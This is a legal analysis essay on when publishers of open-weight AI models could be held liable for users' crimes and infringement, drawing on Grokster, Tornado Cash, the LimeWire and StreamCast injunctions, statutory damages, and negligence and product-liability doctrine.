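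In 2014 prosecutors charged FedEx with drug offences for delivering packages for illegal online pharmacies. They said the company had kept delivering after repeated warnings from officials and after learning that some pharmacy owners had been arrested. But FedEx gave the pharmacies the same delivery service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why, so the court never ruled on FedEx's intent. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

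Just Security concludes that a developer would face a serious risk for conduct comparable to Backpage's, such as configuring a model to make illegal content easier to produce or coaching users to evade safeguards. It would be much harder to convict a developer for general awareness of misuse. The Justice Department seems to agree. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that the same applied to contributing code to an open-source project. His speech was mainly about cryptocurrency and doesn't bind later prosecutors, but his statement fairly describes accomplice law.

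Some crimes require only recklessness, so a prosecutor could try to charge a developer with its own offence rather than with aiding a user's. Indiana prosecuted Ford this way after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, and the jury acquitted the company. The case against a model publisher would usually be harder than the one against Ford, because someone else would have chosen to commit the crime.

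### Tornado Cash

The closest criminal case to an open-weight release may be the prosecution of Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash. Cryptocurrency payments normally leave a public trail. Tornado Cash let people put money into a shared pool and withdraw it later to a new address, which made the trail much harder to follow. Its core programs ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and in 2020 the founders gave up the ability to change them. Like a publisher whose weights are already on other people's computers, they could no longer control who used the software.

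According to Foley & Lardner, prosecutors announced charges in August 2023 against Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm for conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the money-transmitting charge but couldn't agree on the other two. Judge Failla has set a retrial on those two charges for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). As of late August 2026 she had not ruled on the acquittal request Storm filed in September 2025. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him, says he faces up to five years in prison on the existing conviction. The two remaining charges carry up to 40 years.

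Storm's money-transmitting conviction has little bearing on AI, since a model publisher doesn't move anybody's money. The unresolved charges are more relevant because the government has to prove that he joined an agreement to commit those crimes, and showing that he knew criminals used his software isn't enough.

Storm's lawyers told Failla in April 2026 that *Cox* supported his case. The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* reports that prosecutors called the decision "inapposite" and said Storm's conduct bore no resemblance to Cox's. They are right that a copyright decision doesn't control a criminal case, but *Taamneh* and *Rosemond*, which come from the law of accomplices, also require more than knowledge. The government's better argument is that Storm and his partners still ran a website that made the service easier to use, even though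 they had given up control of the core programs. A publisher that posts weights and also runs the model as a hosted service would be in a similar position.

The Crypto Valley Journal (2026) reports that in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the government could not sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs because they weren't property, and that the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025. The court's decision was about what the Treasury may sanction, so it doesn't settle whether Storm is guilty in the criminal case. In February 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill in Congress to protect software developers from prosecution.

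A Dutch court was stricter with a developer who gave up control of his software. In May 2024 it convicted Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, of money laundering and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. Pertsev argued that he couldn't control the software once it was running, but the court held him responsible because he and his partners had designed it to work that way. He appealed. If American courts applied the Dutch court's reasoning to AI, which *Taamneh* and *Cox* make unlikely, nearly every open-weight publisher would be at risk, because release always involves giving up control.

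### The manual for contract killers

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) suggests that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher that meant to help criminals. Paladin Press sold *Hit Man*, a detailed manual for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry, hired by Mildred Horn's former husband, followed its instructions when he murdered Horn, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

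To get an early ruling on free speech, Paladin conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire, and that the book had helped Perry. It argued that *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) protected it anyway. Under *Brandenburg*, the government may not punish people for advocating crime unless they mean to incite imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. The trial judge agreed with Paladin, but the Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not step-by-step instructions that a publisher provides in order to help murderers. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

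No model publisher is likely to make the same concession. The Fourth Circuit thought a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent without the concession, partly from the book's contents and how Paladin advertised it. But the court also recognised that the First Amendment may forbid liability based only on knowing, or being able to foresee, that someone could misuse information. Without that limit, the publisher of a chemistry textbook could be liable if a reader used it to poison someone.

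Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, treats the hit-man case as controversial and would protect most of what chatbots tell people. Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that an encyclopedia had wrongly identified as safe. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claims against the publisher, partly because the threat of liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. Tone adds that the developer of a general model has far less reason to expect a bombing than someone who publishes a guide to blowing up a particular building.

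That is a good argument for protecting a general model, but it doesn't help a publisher that wants the bombing to happen. The publisher in *Winter* made an honest mistake. The inducement rule is easier to reconcile with free speech than most other kinds of liability because it requires proof of a bad purpose.

### Whether weights are speech

*Rice* was about a book, which is plainly speech. It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects a file of weights at all. The best precedents for publishers concern source code, which people write and read. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The Rage reports that Storm's lawyers make a related argument, that his prosecution would criminalise the publication of decentralised software.

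Weights are different because nobody writes them line by line, and a person who opened the file would see only numbers. Rozenshtein, who co-wrote *Untangling AI Openness*, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. Defenders of open models can reply that researchers learn from weights by studying and altering them. They can also say that a model is a means of producing speech, and that restricting a printing press restricts what people can print. I find the first reply stronger, although only a small number of downloaders study or alter the weights.

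Publishers could still be liable even if weights were speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court could treat weights the same way. Whether weights are speech is likely to matter more for a law requiring permission before any release than for a claim against a publisher that promoted a crime.

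### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is the main reason people usually can't sue a social network over a user's defamatory post. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion case to *Taamneh*, the Ninth Circuit held that section 230 barred most of the claims over ISIS videos on YouTube. The Supreme Court resolved the case without deciding the section 230 question, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains.

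Section 230 may not protect a model's own publisher. It excludes information that the defendant helped create or develop, and a model composes its outputs using weights that the publisher trained. The publisher could answer that the user's prompt caused the harmful part, which would be more convincing for some outputs than for others. But if the model runs on the user's own computer, the publisher may not be providing an online service at all. Section 230 also doesn't apply to federal prosecutions or intellectual property claims. A site that only hosts other people's models has a better case for protection, at least if it doesn't promote them itself.

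### A model marketed for undressing photographs

Suppose a company releases an image model with the slogan "Undress anyone". Its download page shows pictures of clothed women beside fake nude versions, and a guide suggests using holiday photographs from social media. A student uses the model to make a naked picture of another student, an adult woman, and posts it in a group chat. The woman sues the company.

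She first has to show that the student who made the picture committed a wrong. Posting it probably invaded her privacy under state law and may have broken a statute on deepfakes. If he had kept the picture to himself, whether he committed a wrong would depend more on the state's law.

Her claim against the company is strong. The company chose a harmful use, advertised it and explained how to carry it out, which goes well beyond serving the public indifferently. In Kagan's terms, it promoted the wrong and made it its own. The company could argue that some adults would happily use the model on pictures of themselves, but its slogan and guide are about other people. A free speech defense is also unlikely to succeed, since the First Amendment doesn't protect advertisements for illegal acts.

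The closest case on marketing is *Soto v. Bushmaster*, which the Congressional Research Service describes in its report on the gun statute. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School said the companies behind the killer's rifle had advertised it for waging war and killing human beings. The Connecticut Supreme Court let them sue under the state's unfair trade practices law. The families later settled for $73 million, so no jury decided whether the advertisements had contributed to the shooting. The undressing model is an easier case in one respect, because the slogan describes exactly what the student did.

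The hardest part would be connecting the company to the student. Hamilton helped one burglar for years, whereas the company has never heard of the student. A court that followed *Taamneh* closely might ask whether the student had seen the slogan or the guide. I think it should be enough that he used the company's model in the way the company recommended, because the model and the instructions were the help it gave. But the victim would still have to prove which model he used, and he could have chosen from many.

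If a publisher released a general image model with neutral documentation and someone else fine-tuned it to undress people, a victim's claim would be against the person who made and promoted that version rather than the publisher. The people suing Stability and SpaceXAI over sexual images of them as children will face a similar problem if they try to prove that the companies wanted users to make such images.

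### A general model used in an attack

Suppose a publisher releases a general language model that is good at programming. Before the release, its engineers found that a skilled attacker could fine-tune the model to write malware. A criminal gang does this and uses the malware to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital can prove that the gang used the model and that the model saved the gang weeks of work.

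The hospital would probably lose a claim for aiding and abetting. The publisher offered the same model to everyone, didn't know the gang existed and did nothing to encourage the attack. The engineers' tests prove the publisher knew some people might misuse the model, but the social networks and gun manufacturers knew that about their products too. The hospital's complaint that the safeguards were too easy to remove resembles Mexico's complaint about serial numbers. A prosecutor would have an even weaker case, because nothing suggests the publisher intended to help the gang.

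The hospital's best argument would come from Thomas's remark about dangerous wares. Its lawyer might argue that a model capable of planning a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon is so dangerous that courts should require less proof of a guilty mind. This argument would be more persuasive for biological weapons than for malware, since any good programming model can write some malware. But Thomas was writing about selling such goods to a terrorist group, and he cited *Direct Sales*, where the pharmacy knew its customer and encouraged his enormous orders. Posting a file for anyone to download is different, and gun manufacturers won their case even though guns are also dangerous wares.

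The result could change if the publisher had dealt with the gang directly. If the gang told the publisher's consulting team what it was planning and the team tuned the model for the attack anyway, the publisher could be liable even though it had advertised nothing. The same would be true if it had given a known terrorist group early access to a model that could help make weapons.

Without evidence like that, the hospital would do better to argue that the publisher was careless to release the model at all, because then it wouldn't have to prove that the publisher wanted anyone to attack a hospital.

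## What a court can order once the weights are public

A copyright owner who proves inducement can ask for money to cover past infringement and for an injunction, a court order meant to prevent more of it. The file-sharing companies faced both. An injunction is a weaker remedy against a publisher of open weights, because other people already hold copies and the publisher has no connection to their computers.

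### The order against StreamCast

In 2006, Judge Wilson of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held StreamCast liable. The record companies and film studios then asked him to shut down its Morpheus software until it had a filter that could "exhaustively" prevent infringement. In October 2007, he granted a narrower injunction.

Wilson applied the test from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case. The copyright owner must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that money would not be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardship favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. Infringement alone doesn't prove irreparable injury, but Wilson found it on two other grounds. StreamCast very probably couldn't pay for all the infringement it had induced. People who had found songs on Morpheus could also keep copying them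 by other means, and the plaintiffs couldn't recover damages from StreamCast for that.

StreamCast said it had reformed and pointed to a version of Morpheus with a filter, which it had begun distributing in November 2006 and was urging people to adopt. Judge Wilson was suspicious because the company had started filtering only after losing and had reserved the right to stop. He held that distributing Morpheus without a filter would still be inducement even if StreamCast never promoted piracy again, since its earlier promotion had brought in its users. "The bell simply cannot be unrung," he wrote. In *Fung* (2013), the Ninth Circuit was more willing to believe that a company can abandon a bad purpose, at least if it actively discourages infringement.

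Wilson still refused to ban Morpheus. A ban might have given the plaintiffs control over a product with substantial lawful uses, and copyright doesn't entitle them to that control. Requiring a perfect filter would have amounted to a ban, since nobody had one. He also doubted that a shutdown would work. He had found in 2003 that people could keep sharing files with little interruption even if StreamCast switched off all its computers. He thought the plaintiffs were probably better off if StreamCast stayed open and persuaded people to install a filtered version.

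Wilson therefore required StreamCast to put a filter in future versions and encourage users of old versions to upgrade. The filter had to be as effective as possible while preserving the software's main lawful functions, and its cost was to be only a minor consideration. StreamCast had to start filtering a work once the owner had supplied its title and artist, certified ownership and shown that a copy was available on Morpheus. Because the technical arguments were likely to continue for years, Wilson also decided to appoint a special master, an expert who would help him. *StreamCast auditions fingerprinting companies* (Los Angeles Times, 2008) reports that he chose the forensic software analyst Andy Johnson-Laird, and that StreamCast invited filtering companies to submit proposals.

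StreamCast couldn't force users to upgrade old copies of its software, which lacked its new filter. The company behind Kazaa, a rival program, couldn't force upgrades either. StreamCast estimated that the filter blocked 92.5% of copyrighted audio and video files, but it admitted that only about a third of download sessions in December 2006 and January 2007 used the filtered software. If users with and without the filter tried to download a similar mix of files, the filter stopped only about 31% of attempted infringing downloads (92.5% of one-third).

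Even the 92.5% figure was doubtful, because the plaintiffs showed that people could still download every song in the Billboard Top 40 after the filter came out. StreamCast had copied its list of artists from the recording industry trade association's website, and later discovered that the site listed only artists with gold or platinum records.

### How LimeWire ended

The injunction against LimeWire was much harsher, although both sides agreed to its terms. Judge Wood signed it in October 2010, five months after finding the company liable. It required LimeWire to disable the software's "searching, downloading, uploading, file trading, and/or file distribution functionality" (InformationWeek, *LimeWire Ordered To Shut Down*).

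According to Loeb & Loeb's *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Wire LLC* (2010), the injunction against LimeWire covered old copies of the program as well as current ones. LimeWire had to give users a tool for uninstalling it and get the record companies' permission before offering a new version. Anyone who bought the company's assets had to agree to obey the injunction.

By then people had downloaded LimeWire an estimated 200 million times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LimeWire goes down, but where do its users go?* (2010). An anonymous developer soon released a modified version, LimeWire Pirate Edition. The record companies alleged that the developer was a current or former LimeWire employee, which LimeWire and the developer both denied. Judge Wood ordered the new version's website to close, and the developer shut it down rather than risk being identified by fighting the order. That stopped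 downloads from the site but did not delete the copies people already had.

The damages trial began in May 2011 and ended within two weeks, when the record companies settled for $105 million, according to JURIST's *Record companies reach settlement with file-sharing site LimeWire* (2011). That was about $9,500 for each of the roughly 11,000 recordings in the case.

Before the trial, Wood barred LimeWire from arguing that other illegal services would have induced the same infringement anyway, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Group LLC* (2011). A court would probably also bar a model publisher from arguing that its users would otherwise have turned to another publisher that promoted piracy. The publisher could still argue, as Fung did, that a particular infringement involved somebody else's product.

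### Counting the damages

A copyright owner can ask for its actual losses and the infringer's profits, or it can choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of either. Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A publisher that has induced infringement is at serious risk of the higher limit, because intentionally promoting infringement is usually wilful.

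The $1 billion verdict against Cox, which did not survive the appeals, covered 10,017 works and shows how quickly these sums add up.

| Award per work | Total for 10,017 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the minimum | $7.5 million |
| $7,500, the amount in a 2010 case against Usenet.com | $75.1 million |
| $30,000, the maximum without wilfulness | $300.5 million |
| About $99,830, the jury's award against Cox | $1 billion |
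| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $1.5 billion |

The highest possible total of statutory damages is 200 times the lowest for the same works. The copyright scholars Samuelson and Wheatland criticise US law for giving courts little guidance on where in this range to set an award. They also note that the United States is unusual in letting plaintiffs choose statutory damages at any time before final judgment.

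The record companies suing LimeWire wanted a separate statutory award for every user who had infringed each work. Judge Wood thought the wording of the statute made this a close question, but she rejected the claim because the total could have reached trillions of dollars. She decided that a copyright owner gets one award per work from the company that induced the infringement, however many people infringed. A jury can still consider the number of infringers when it chooses an amount within the statutory range.

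Wood's rule favours owners with large catalogues. A record company with 10,000 songs could seek up to $1.5 billion in statutory damages from a publisher that promoted its music model for copying them. The studio in the T-shirt example could get at most $150,000 if it sued over a single film, even if thousands of shops had printed the character. It could ask for its actual losses and the publisher's profits instead, but it would have to prove them, and a publisher that gave its model away might have made no profit from it.

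An independent illustrator may not be able to claim statutory damages, because such damages are generally available only for works registered before the infringement began. Registration matters less for an injunction. Wilson held that his injunction could cover all the plaintiffs' copyrights, registered or not, including those in works they had not yet created.

### What an order could do about weights

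Suppose the publisher in the T-shirt example advertised its image model for copying the studio's characters and lost an inducement case. A court could order it to remove the advertisements and sample pictures, take down its download page, delete the copies it had uploaded to hosting sites, and withdraw any script or add-on made for copying the characters. These steps would make the model harder to find, and removing the advertisements would end the encouragement that made the publisher liable.

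The order wouldn't bind a stranger who had already copied the model to another site, because an injunction generally covers only the defendant, its staff and people who knowingly act together with them. If the stranger described the model neutrally, the studio would also have no good inducement claim against them. The hobbyist's variant would stay online too, unless the studio sued the hobbyist or persuaded the hosting site to remove it.

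If a court held that the weights themselves contained copies of a studio's films, the studio could sue anyone who distributed the weights, and the court could order infringing copies destroyed. The studio would still have to find the people who had them, and some would be abroad or anonymous.

Even Wilson's modest plan for old copies would be hard to apply to weights. StreamCast could urge people to upgrade each time they opened an old version of Morpheus. A file of weights can't display a message, and the person running it may be using software the publisher didn't write. The publisher could put a warning on its website, but people who had already downloaded the model would have little reason to go back and read it.

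An order about future models would be more useful. The studio could give the publisher a list of its characters, with proof of ownership and examples of prompts that produced them, much as Judge Wilson required notice of each song. The publisher would then have to train its next model to refuse those prompts and test whether it did. But a hobbyist could remove the refusals by fine-tuning, or keep using the old model. The order should also leave room for lawful uses such as parody, which would be prevented if the model refused every prompt that named a character.

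A studio might therefore ask the court to bar the publisher from releasing weights again and limit it to offering future models as a hosted service. This would prevent more copies that can't be recalled, but it comes close to the ban Judge Wilson refused to impose, because people could no longer run the publisher's new models privately. A court should at least require evidence that narrower measures won't work. Wilson left a shutdown available in case StreamCast disobeyed his order.

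The publisher's inability to recover the released copies would help the studio prove that money isn't an adequate remedy, but it would also make the injunction less likely to solve the problem. A court would be wrong to order the publisher to stop all infringement with the old model, because the publisher couldn't comply. Wilson rejected a similar demand because no available technology could meet it.

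A court can award damages even if the copies can't be recovered, but the plaintiff can collect only if the publisher has money that an American court can reach. A large company with American customers or bank accounts is an obvious target. A small foreign publisher could ignore the judgment unless a court in its own country agreed to enforce it, and an anonymous group might never receive the complaint. Setting up a thinly funded company to publish a model may not protect the people behind it, since Judge Wood held LimeWire's chairman personally liable for inducement.

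### Whether *Grokster* deterred anyone

The best-known evidence suggests that the lawsuits over file sharing did little to reduce the supply of file-sharing software. In *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities* (2011), the law professor Rebecca Giblin counted projects in the "file sharing" category of SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source software. The count rose from 2,180 on 24 October 2007 to 3,502 on 23 December 2008, an increase of about 61%. She also cites estimates that nearly 10 million people at a time were sharing files by 2007.

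These counts support the conclusion that the lawsuits failed to stop the supply of file-sharing programs from growing. They don't show what *Grokster* caused, so they can't establish Giblin's stronger claim, in *How litigation only spurred on P2P file sharing*, that the law produced a "massive increase" in supply. The first count came more than two years after the decision, and Giblin acknowledges that there are no reliable earlier figures to compare it with. Some of the growth may reflect the growth of SourceForge or of open-source programming. Some of the projects counted may also be unfinished, abandoned or unused, and a file-sharing program can be lawful.

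Her explanation for the failure is more persuasive than the numbers. She argues that judges had developed secondary liability for products like printing presses and video recorders, which were expensive to make. Their manufacturers wanted a profit and kept their designs secret, so there were only a few companies to sue. By contrast, a Princeton professor wrote a working file-sharing program in 15 lines of code, and other programmers spent a week trying to beat it for no reward. People could give such programs away and publish the code for others to improve, so they could still make new ones after a company was closed.

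BitTorrent is Giblin's main example. Its inventor, Bram Cohen, published the code and at first had no plan to make money from it. By the time Giblin wrote, copyright owners had sued people like Fung, who ran websites for finding the files, but they had never sued a provider of BitTorrent software over its users' infringement. Cohen's company promoted lawful uses and tried to keep infringing files out of its search engine. *Grokster* encourages this behaviour, but the example is weak evidence of deterrence because Cohen had released BitTorrent before the decision.

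The LimeWire shutdown raises the same difficulty. Jon Healey of the Los Angeles Times predicted that it would send users to other sources of pirated music, and thought that offering them a legal LimeWire service at the same time would have reduced infringement more. His prediction was sensible, but he made it as LimeWire closed, before anyone could measure what its users did next.

### Models that cost more to make

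Giblin's argument applies poorly to large base models. Training one takes a lot of computing power and skilled labour, so the developer is usually a company with investors, a public name and something to lose. There are far fewer such companies than there were hobbyists able to write a file-sharing program. A large damages award against one company could plausibly change how the others advertise their models, or whether they release weights.

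Fine-tuning looks much more like file-sharing. The hobbyist in the T-shirt example needed a few hundred film stills and somebody else's base model, but no investors. Suing one hobbyist would do little to discourage the next, especially if hobbyists share their work anonymously and for free. So the threat of damages is likely to influence the first release of a base model most, and to have very little effect on what people do with it afterwards.

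The high cost of base models also makes it easier for the law to deter too much. EFF's warning that *Grokster* would chill innovation was partly about products that companies would never build, which a count of hobby projects wouldn't include. An investor considering an open-weight music model has to allow for possible awards ranging from millions of dollars to more than a billion for the same catalogue. Cox won only after a trial and two appeals, and a start-up might not survive that long.

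Publishers can reduce this risk more easily than StreamCast's competitors could in 2005. After *Cox*, a company that releases a general-purpose model and doesn't promote infringement has a good defence. Investors' remaining worries are the cost of proving that defence and claims that don't depend on the publisher's purpose, such as the claim that the weights are themselves copies.

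## Rules that do not depend on the publisher's purpose

The hospital in the earlier example, whose computers a criminal gang shut down, would do better to sue the model's publisher for negligence than for aiding and abetting. It would have to prove that the publisher failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to the damage. Product liability, the law on defective goods, sometimes doesn't require proof of carelessness.

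These rules are of little use to the studio with the T-shirts because they mainly protect people against injury and property damage. Federal copyright law would probably also override a state negligence claim over copied characters, since otherwise a record company could avoid *Cox* by suing the internet provider for negligence.

### Negligence, step by step

Courts can hear negligence claims against AI developers without a new statute, as the legal site Lawfare points out. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best general rule for AI models, though most scholars of AI liability prefer a stricter rule.

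The victim must first show that the publisher owed a duty of care. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A disclaimer in the model's licence therefore wouldn't defeat a claim by a patient who never agreed to it.

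Judges can still decide that no duty exists in a whole category of cases. A car dealer, for example, has no duty to check that customers have driving licences. But in 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation storing anthrax had a duty to guard against theft and criminal use. The case for a duty is therefore stronger for a model that could design a new pathogen than for a general programming model. Courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a patient injured by a cancelled operation may have a better claim than a hospital that only lost money.

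In deciding whether a publisher breached its duty, courts give a lot of weight to what other companies in the industry do. A 2024 RAND report by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, whose findings barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024) reproduces, advises developers to test for dangerous capabilities, train models to behave safely, and release them in ways that make others less likely to remove the safeguards. It also recommends monitoring use through an API, which a publisher can't do with weights on other people's computers, so a plaintiff could argue that such a publisher should be more careful before release. If other publishers routinely test maliciously fine-tuned copies, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a publisher that doesn't will look careless.

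These tests matter much more in a negligence case than in an inducement case. A publisher that finds a serious danger and fixes it has good evidence of care, but if it releases the model unchanged, the plaintiff can use the test results as evidence against it.

The court must also consider the benefits of release. Open weights let outside researchers study a model and let defenders look for flaws in their own systems. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself with one that can only find flaws in simple code. The first needs a much stronger justification. If criminals can already get equally capable models elsewhere, one more release may do more good than harm, so releasing the same model could be careless one year and reasonable two years later.

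### Causation and the user's crime

The patient must prove that the gang used this model and wouldn't have succeeded without it. She must also prove that she wouldn't have been harmed if the publisher had been careful. If the publisher skipped a safety test, for instance, she must show that the test would have led it to withhold or change the model. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims and that developers should therefore face strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault.

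Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan concedes that this version of the rule is especially generous to plaintiffs, but he finds the same tendency throughout negligence law.

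This leniency won't help a victim who can't identify the model, and identifying it is harder when nobody has logs of its use. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier kind of release. He thinks negligence law partly corrects the problem, because choosing that release without a good reason may itself be careless. But it can do so only if the case gets far enough for someone to examine the choice, and a victim who doesn't know which model the gang used doesn't know whom to sue.

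Courts have occasionally solved this kind of problem by dividing liability among manufacturers. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let people harmed by the drug DES recover from its makers according to their market shares. Making every publisher of an AI model pay a share would be harder to justify, because DES was essentially the same whoever made it, while AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards.

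The publisher will also argue that the gang's crime, not the release, caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now generally accept this argument only if the crime was unforeseeable. Companies and researchers have often warned about AI-assisted hacking, so a publisher would struggle to call it a surprise unless the attack was of a completely new kind. Foreseeability can allow a negligence claim to proceed, although in *Cox* proof that the company could expect its customers to infringe did not help the record companies.

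Even so, the RAND report predicts that the law will vary by state, as it has for guns. Some courts require the misuse to have been especially foreseeable, and others reject such claims for reasons of public policy. A publisher could therefore be liable for the same conduct in one state but not in another.

Strict liability would avoid some of these disputes, but it would cover too much. Ramakrishnan describes a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner can rob a cryptocurrency wallet. He also describes a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. It would be unreasonable to make the original developer pay in either case merely because it supplied the model.

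Strict liability limited to abnormally dangerous abilities is more plausible. But courts have usually refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. They are also reluctant to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it becomes common, and many companies may soon release models with similar abilities.

### Whether a model can have a defective design

A victim can use product liability only if the court treats the model as a product, and courts disagree about whether software is one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida held that an AI chatbot was a product. In 2023, a California court decided that social media platforms were not products, but it let negligence claims against them proceed.

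Product liability is also hard to apply to open releases because it covers commercial sales and distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks it almost certainly doesn't reach a publisher with no commercial motive. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid hosting may be covered, much as a company is when it hands out free samples. Product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a drawback of extending it to every release is that a hobbyist who put a defective model into a free app might be liable along with the company that trained it.

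In many states, the plaintiff must also show that a reasonable alternative design existed, meaning a practical change that would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. California's rule is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under its standard jury instruction, once plaintiffs prove that the design was a substantial factor in their injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design.

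The patient might suggest removing malware from the training data, but this could also make the model worse at helping people defend their computers. She might suggest safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but Ramakrishnan says researchers have not yet succeeded in developing them. Her remaining suggestion would be a hosted service, which the publisher could monitor.

A hosted service is more a different way of supplying the model than a different design for the weights. If courts accepted it as an alternative design, nearly every open-weight model would have a safer alternative, and the jury would have to decide whether the benefits of openness justified the extra danger. Ramakrishnan argues that such questions fit negligence better, because they are about the care a company took in releasing a model, and the model itself may not be defective. He also points out that developers discover weights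 through training and don't design them part by part. Asking a jury about "an alternative design" may distract it from a simpler question, such as why nobody tested the model properly.

### A design test in place of *Sony*

A similar test could replace *Sony*'s rule in copyright. One proposal would make AI developers liable for users' infringement if they had a reasonable alternative design or process that would have reduced it. A court would consider whether the developer had tested the model by trying to make it infringe, filtered prompts and outputs, and cut off repeat infringers. Refusing to let outside researchers examine the model could also count against the developer.

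The proposal addresses a weakness in *Sony*, which gives companies little reason to take cheap precautions. One argument for it was that *Sony* might protect only developers with no continuing relationship with their users, which would discourage useful updates. *Cox* has largely removed that concern. Lower courts also couldn't adopt the proposal after *Cox*, so Congress would have to change the law.

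The test would also need adjusting for open weights. Publishers of open weights cannot filter prompts or cut off users, and if a court held that against them, open release would itself be unreasonable. A fairer test would consider only the precautions a publisher could take before release, such as reducing memorisation. Even then, judges would have to decide which precautions were reasonable at a particular time in a fast-moving and secretive industry. Justice Breyer doubted in *Grokster* that judges were good at this.

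### Does openness earn an exemption?

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving a model away should not exempt its publisher from the duty of care. He compares such an exemption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits over harm they caused. Even if releasing a model is generous and useful to the public, he does not think that excuses carelessness.

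The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz takes the opposite view in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. The firm would presume that users are responsible for the outputs they ask for, unless the developer is clearly at fault. It argues that if developers are liable for what others do with their models, they will try to restrict those uses and will be less likely to release the weights. Start-ups would suffer most because they can't afford long lawsuits.

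The firm has invested in Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both publish open weights. It says it wants a market that the public trusts because its funds last 10 to 20 years. That may be true, but both companies are also worth more if they don't have to pay for other people's misconduct. The firm's argument deserves an answer despite this financial interest.

Choi would presumably answer that the duty of care requires only reasonable precautions, so a careful publisher has little to fear. The investors could reply that a publisher may not learn what a jury considers reasonable until years after the release. Even a careful start-up might settle a weak claim to avoid a trial. Ramakrishnan takes this problem seriously and suggests that judges dismiss many misuse claims early. He rejects the view, which he attributes to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, that the makers of specific applications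 should be liable but the makers of base models never should be.

The proposed presumption would protect careless publishers as well as careful ones. The firm's main example of an exception is a developer that "intentionally designs a product to commit wrongdoing". That could be narrower than *Grokster*, which covers a company that promotes infringement with a product it designed for ordinary uses. Under the presumption, the patient would probably lose even if the publisher had ignored clear evidence that its model could attack hospitals. But in the same guide, the firm endorses weighing risks against benefits in product liability cases, a test that doesn't require intent, so its position leaves more room for liability than the presumption suggests.

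dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* offers a better principle for defending open weights. Developers answer for training and release, product builders for the permissions they give a model, and users for deliberate misuse. A publisher shouldn't have to answer for the gang's decision to attack a hospital. But it did control whether to test the model and whether to release it, so this principle supports a duty of care at that stage.

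In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey warn against choosing a single rule for everything called AI. They expect negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation each to suit different uses and harms. This makes sense for open-weight models, which can cause harm by malfunctioning, as when a medical model gives a patient the wrong dose, or by doing what the user asked, as when a programming model writes malware.

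An intent test suits copyright better than it suits dangerous capabilities. In copyright, the test is fairly predictable and protects products with lawful uses, and a studio can usually find the people selling infringing goods. A patient injured in an attack is unlikely to find the gang responsible, let alone collect damages from it. If the model's publisher is liable only when it intended the attack, the patient will probably get nothing, and the publisher will have little financial reason to prevent the next one.

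Negligence liability is an incomplete incentive to prevent a disaster that kills thousands of people, because no company can pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan also fears that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them. He concludes that regulators or independent experts need to check models in advance.

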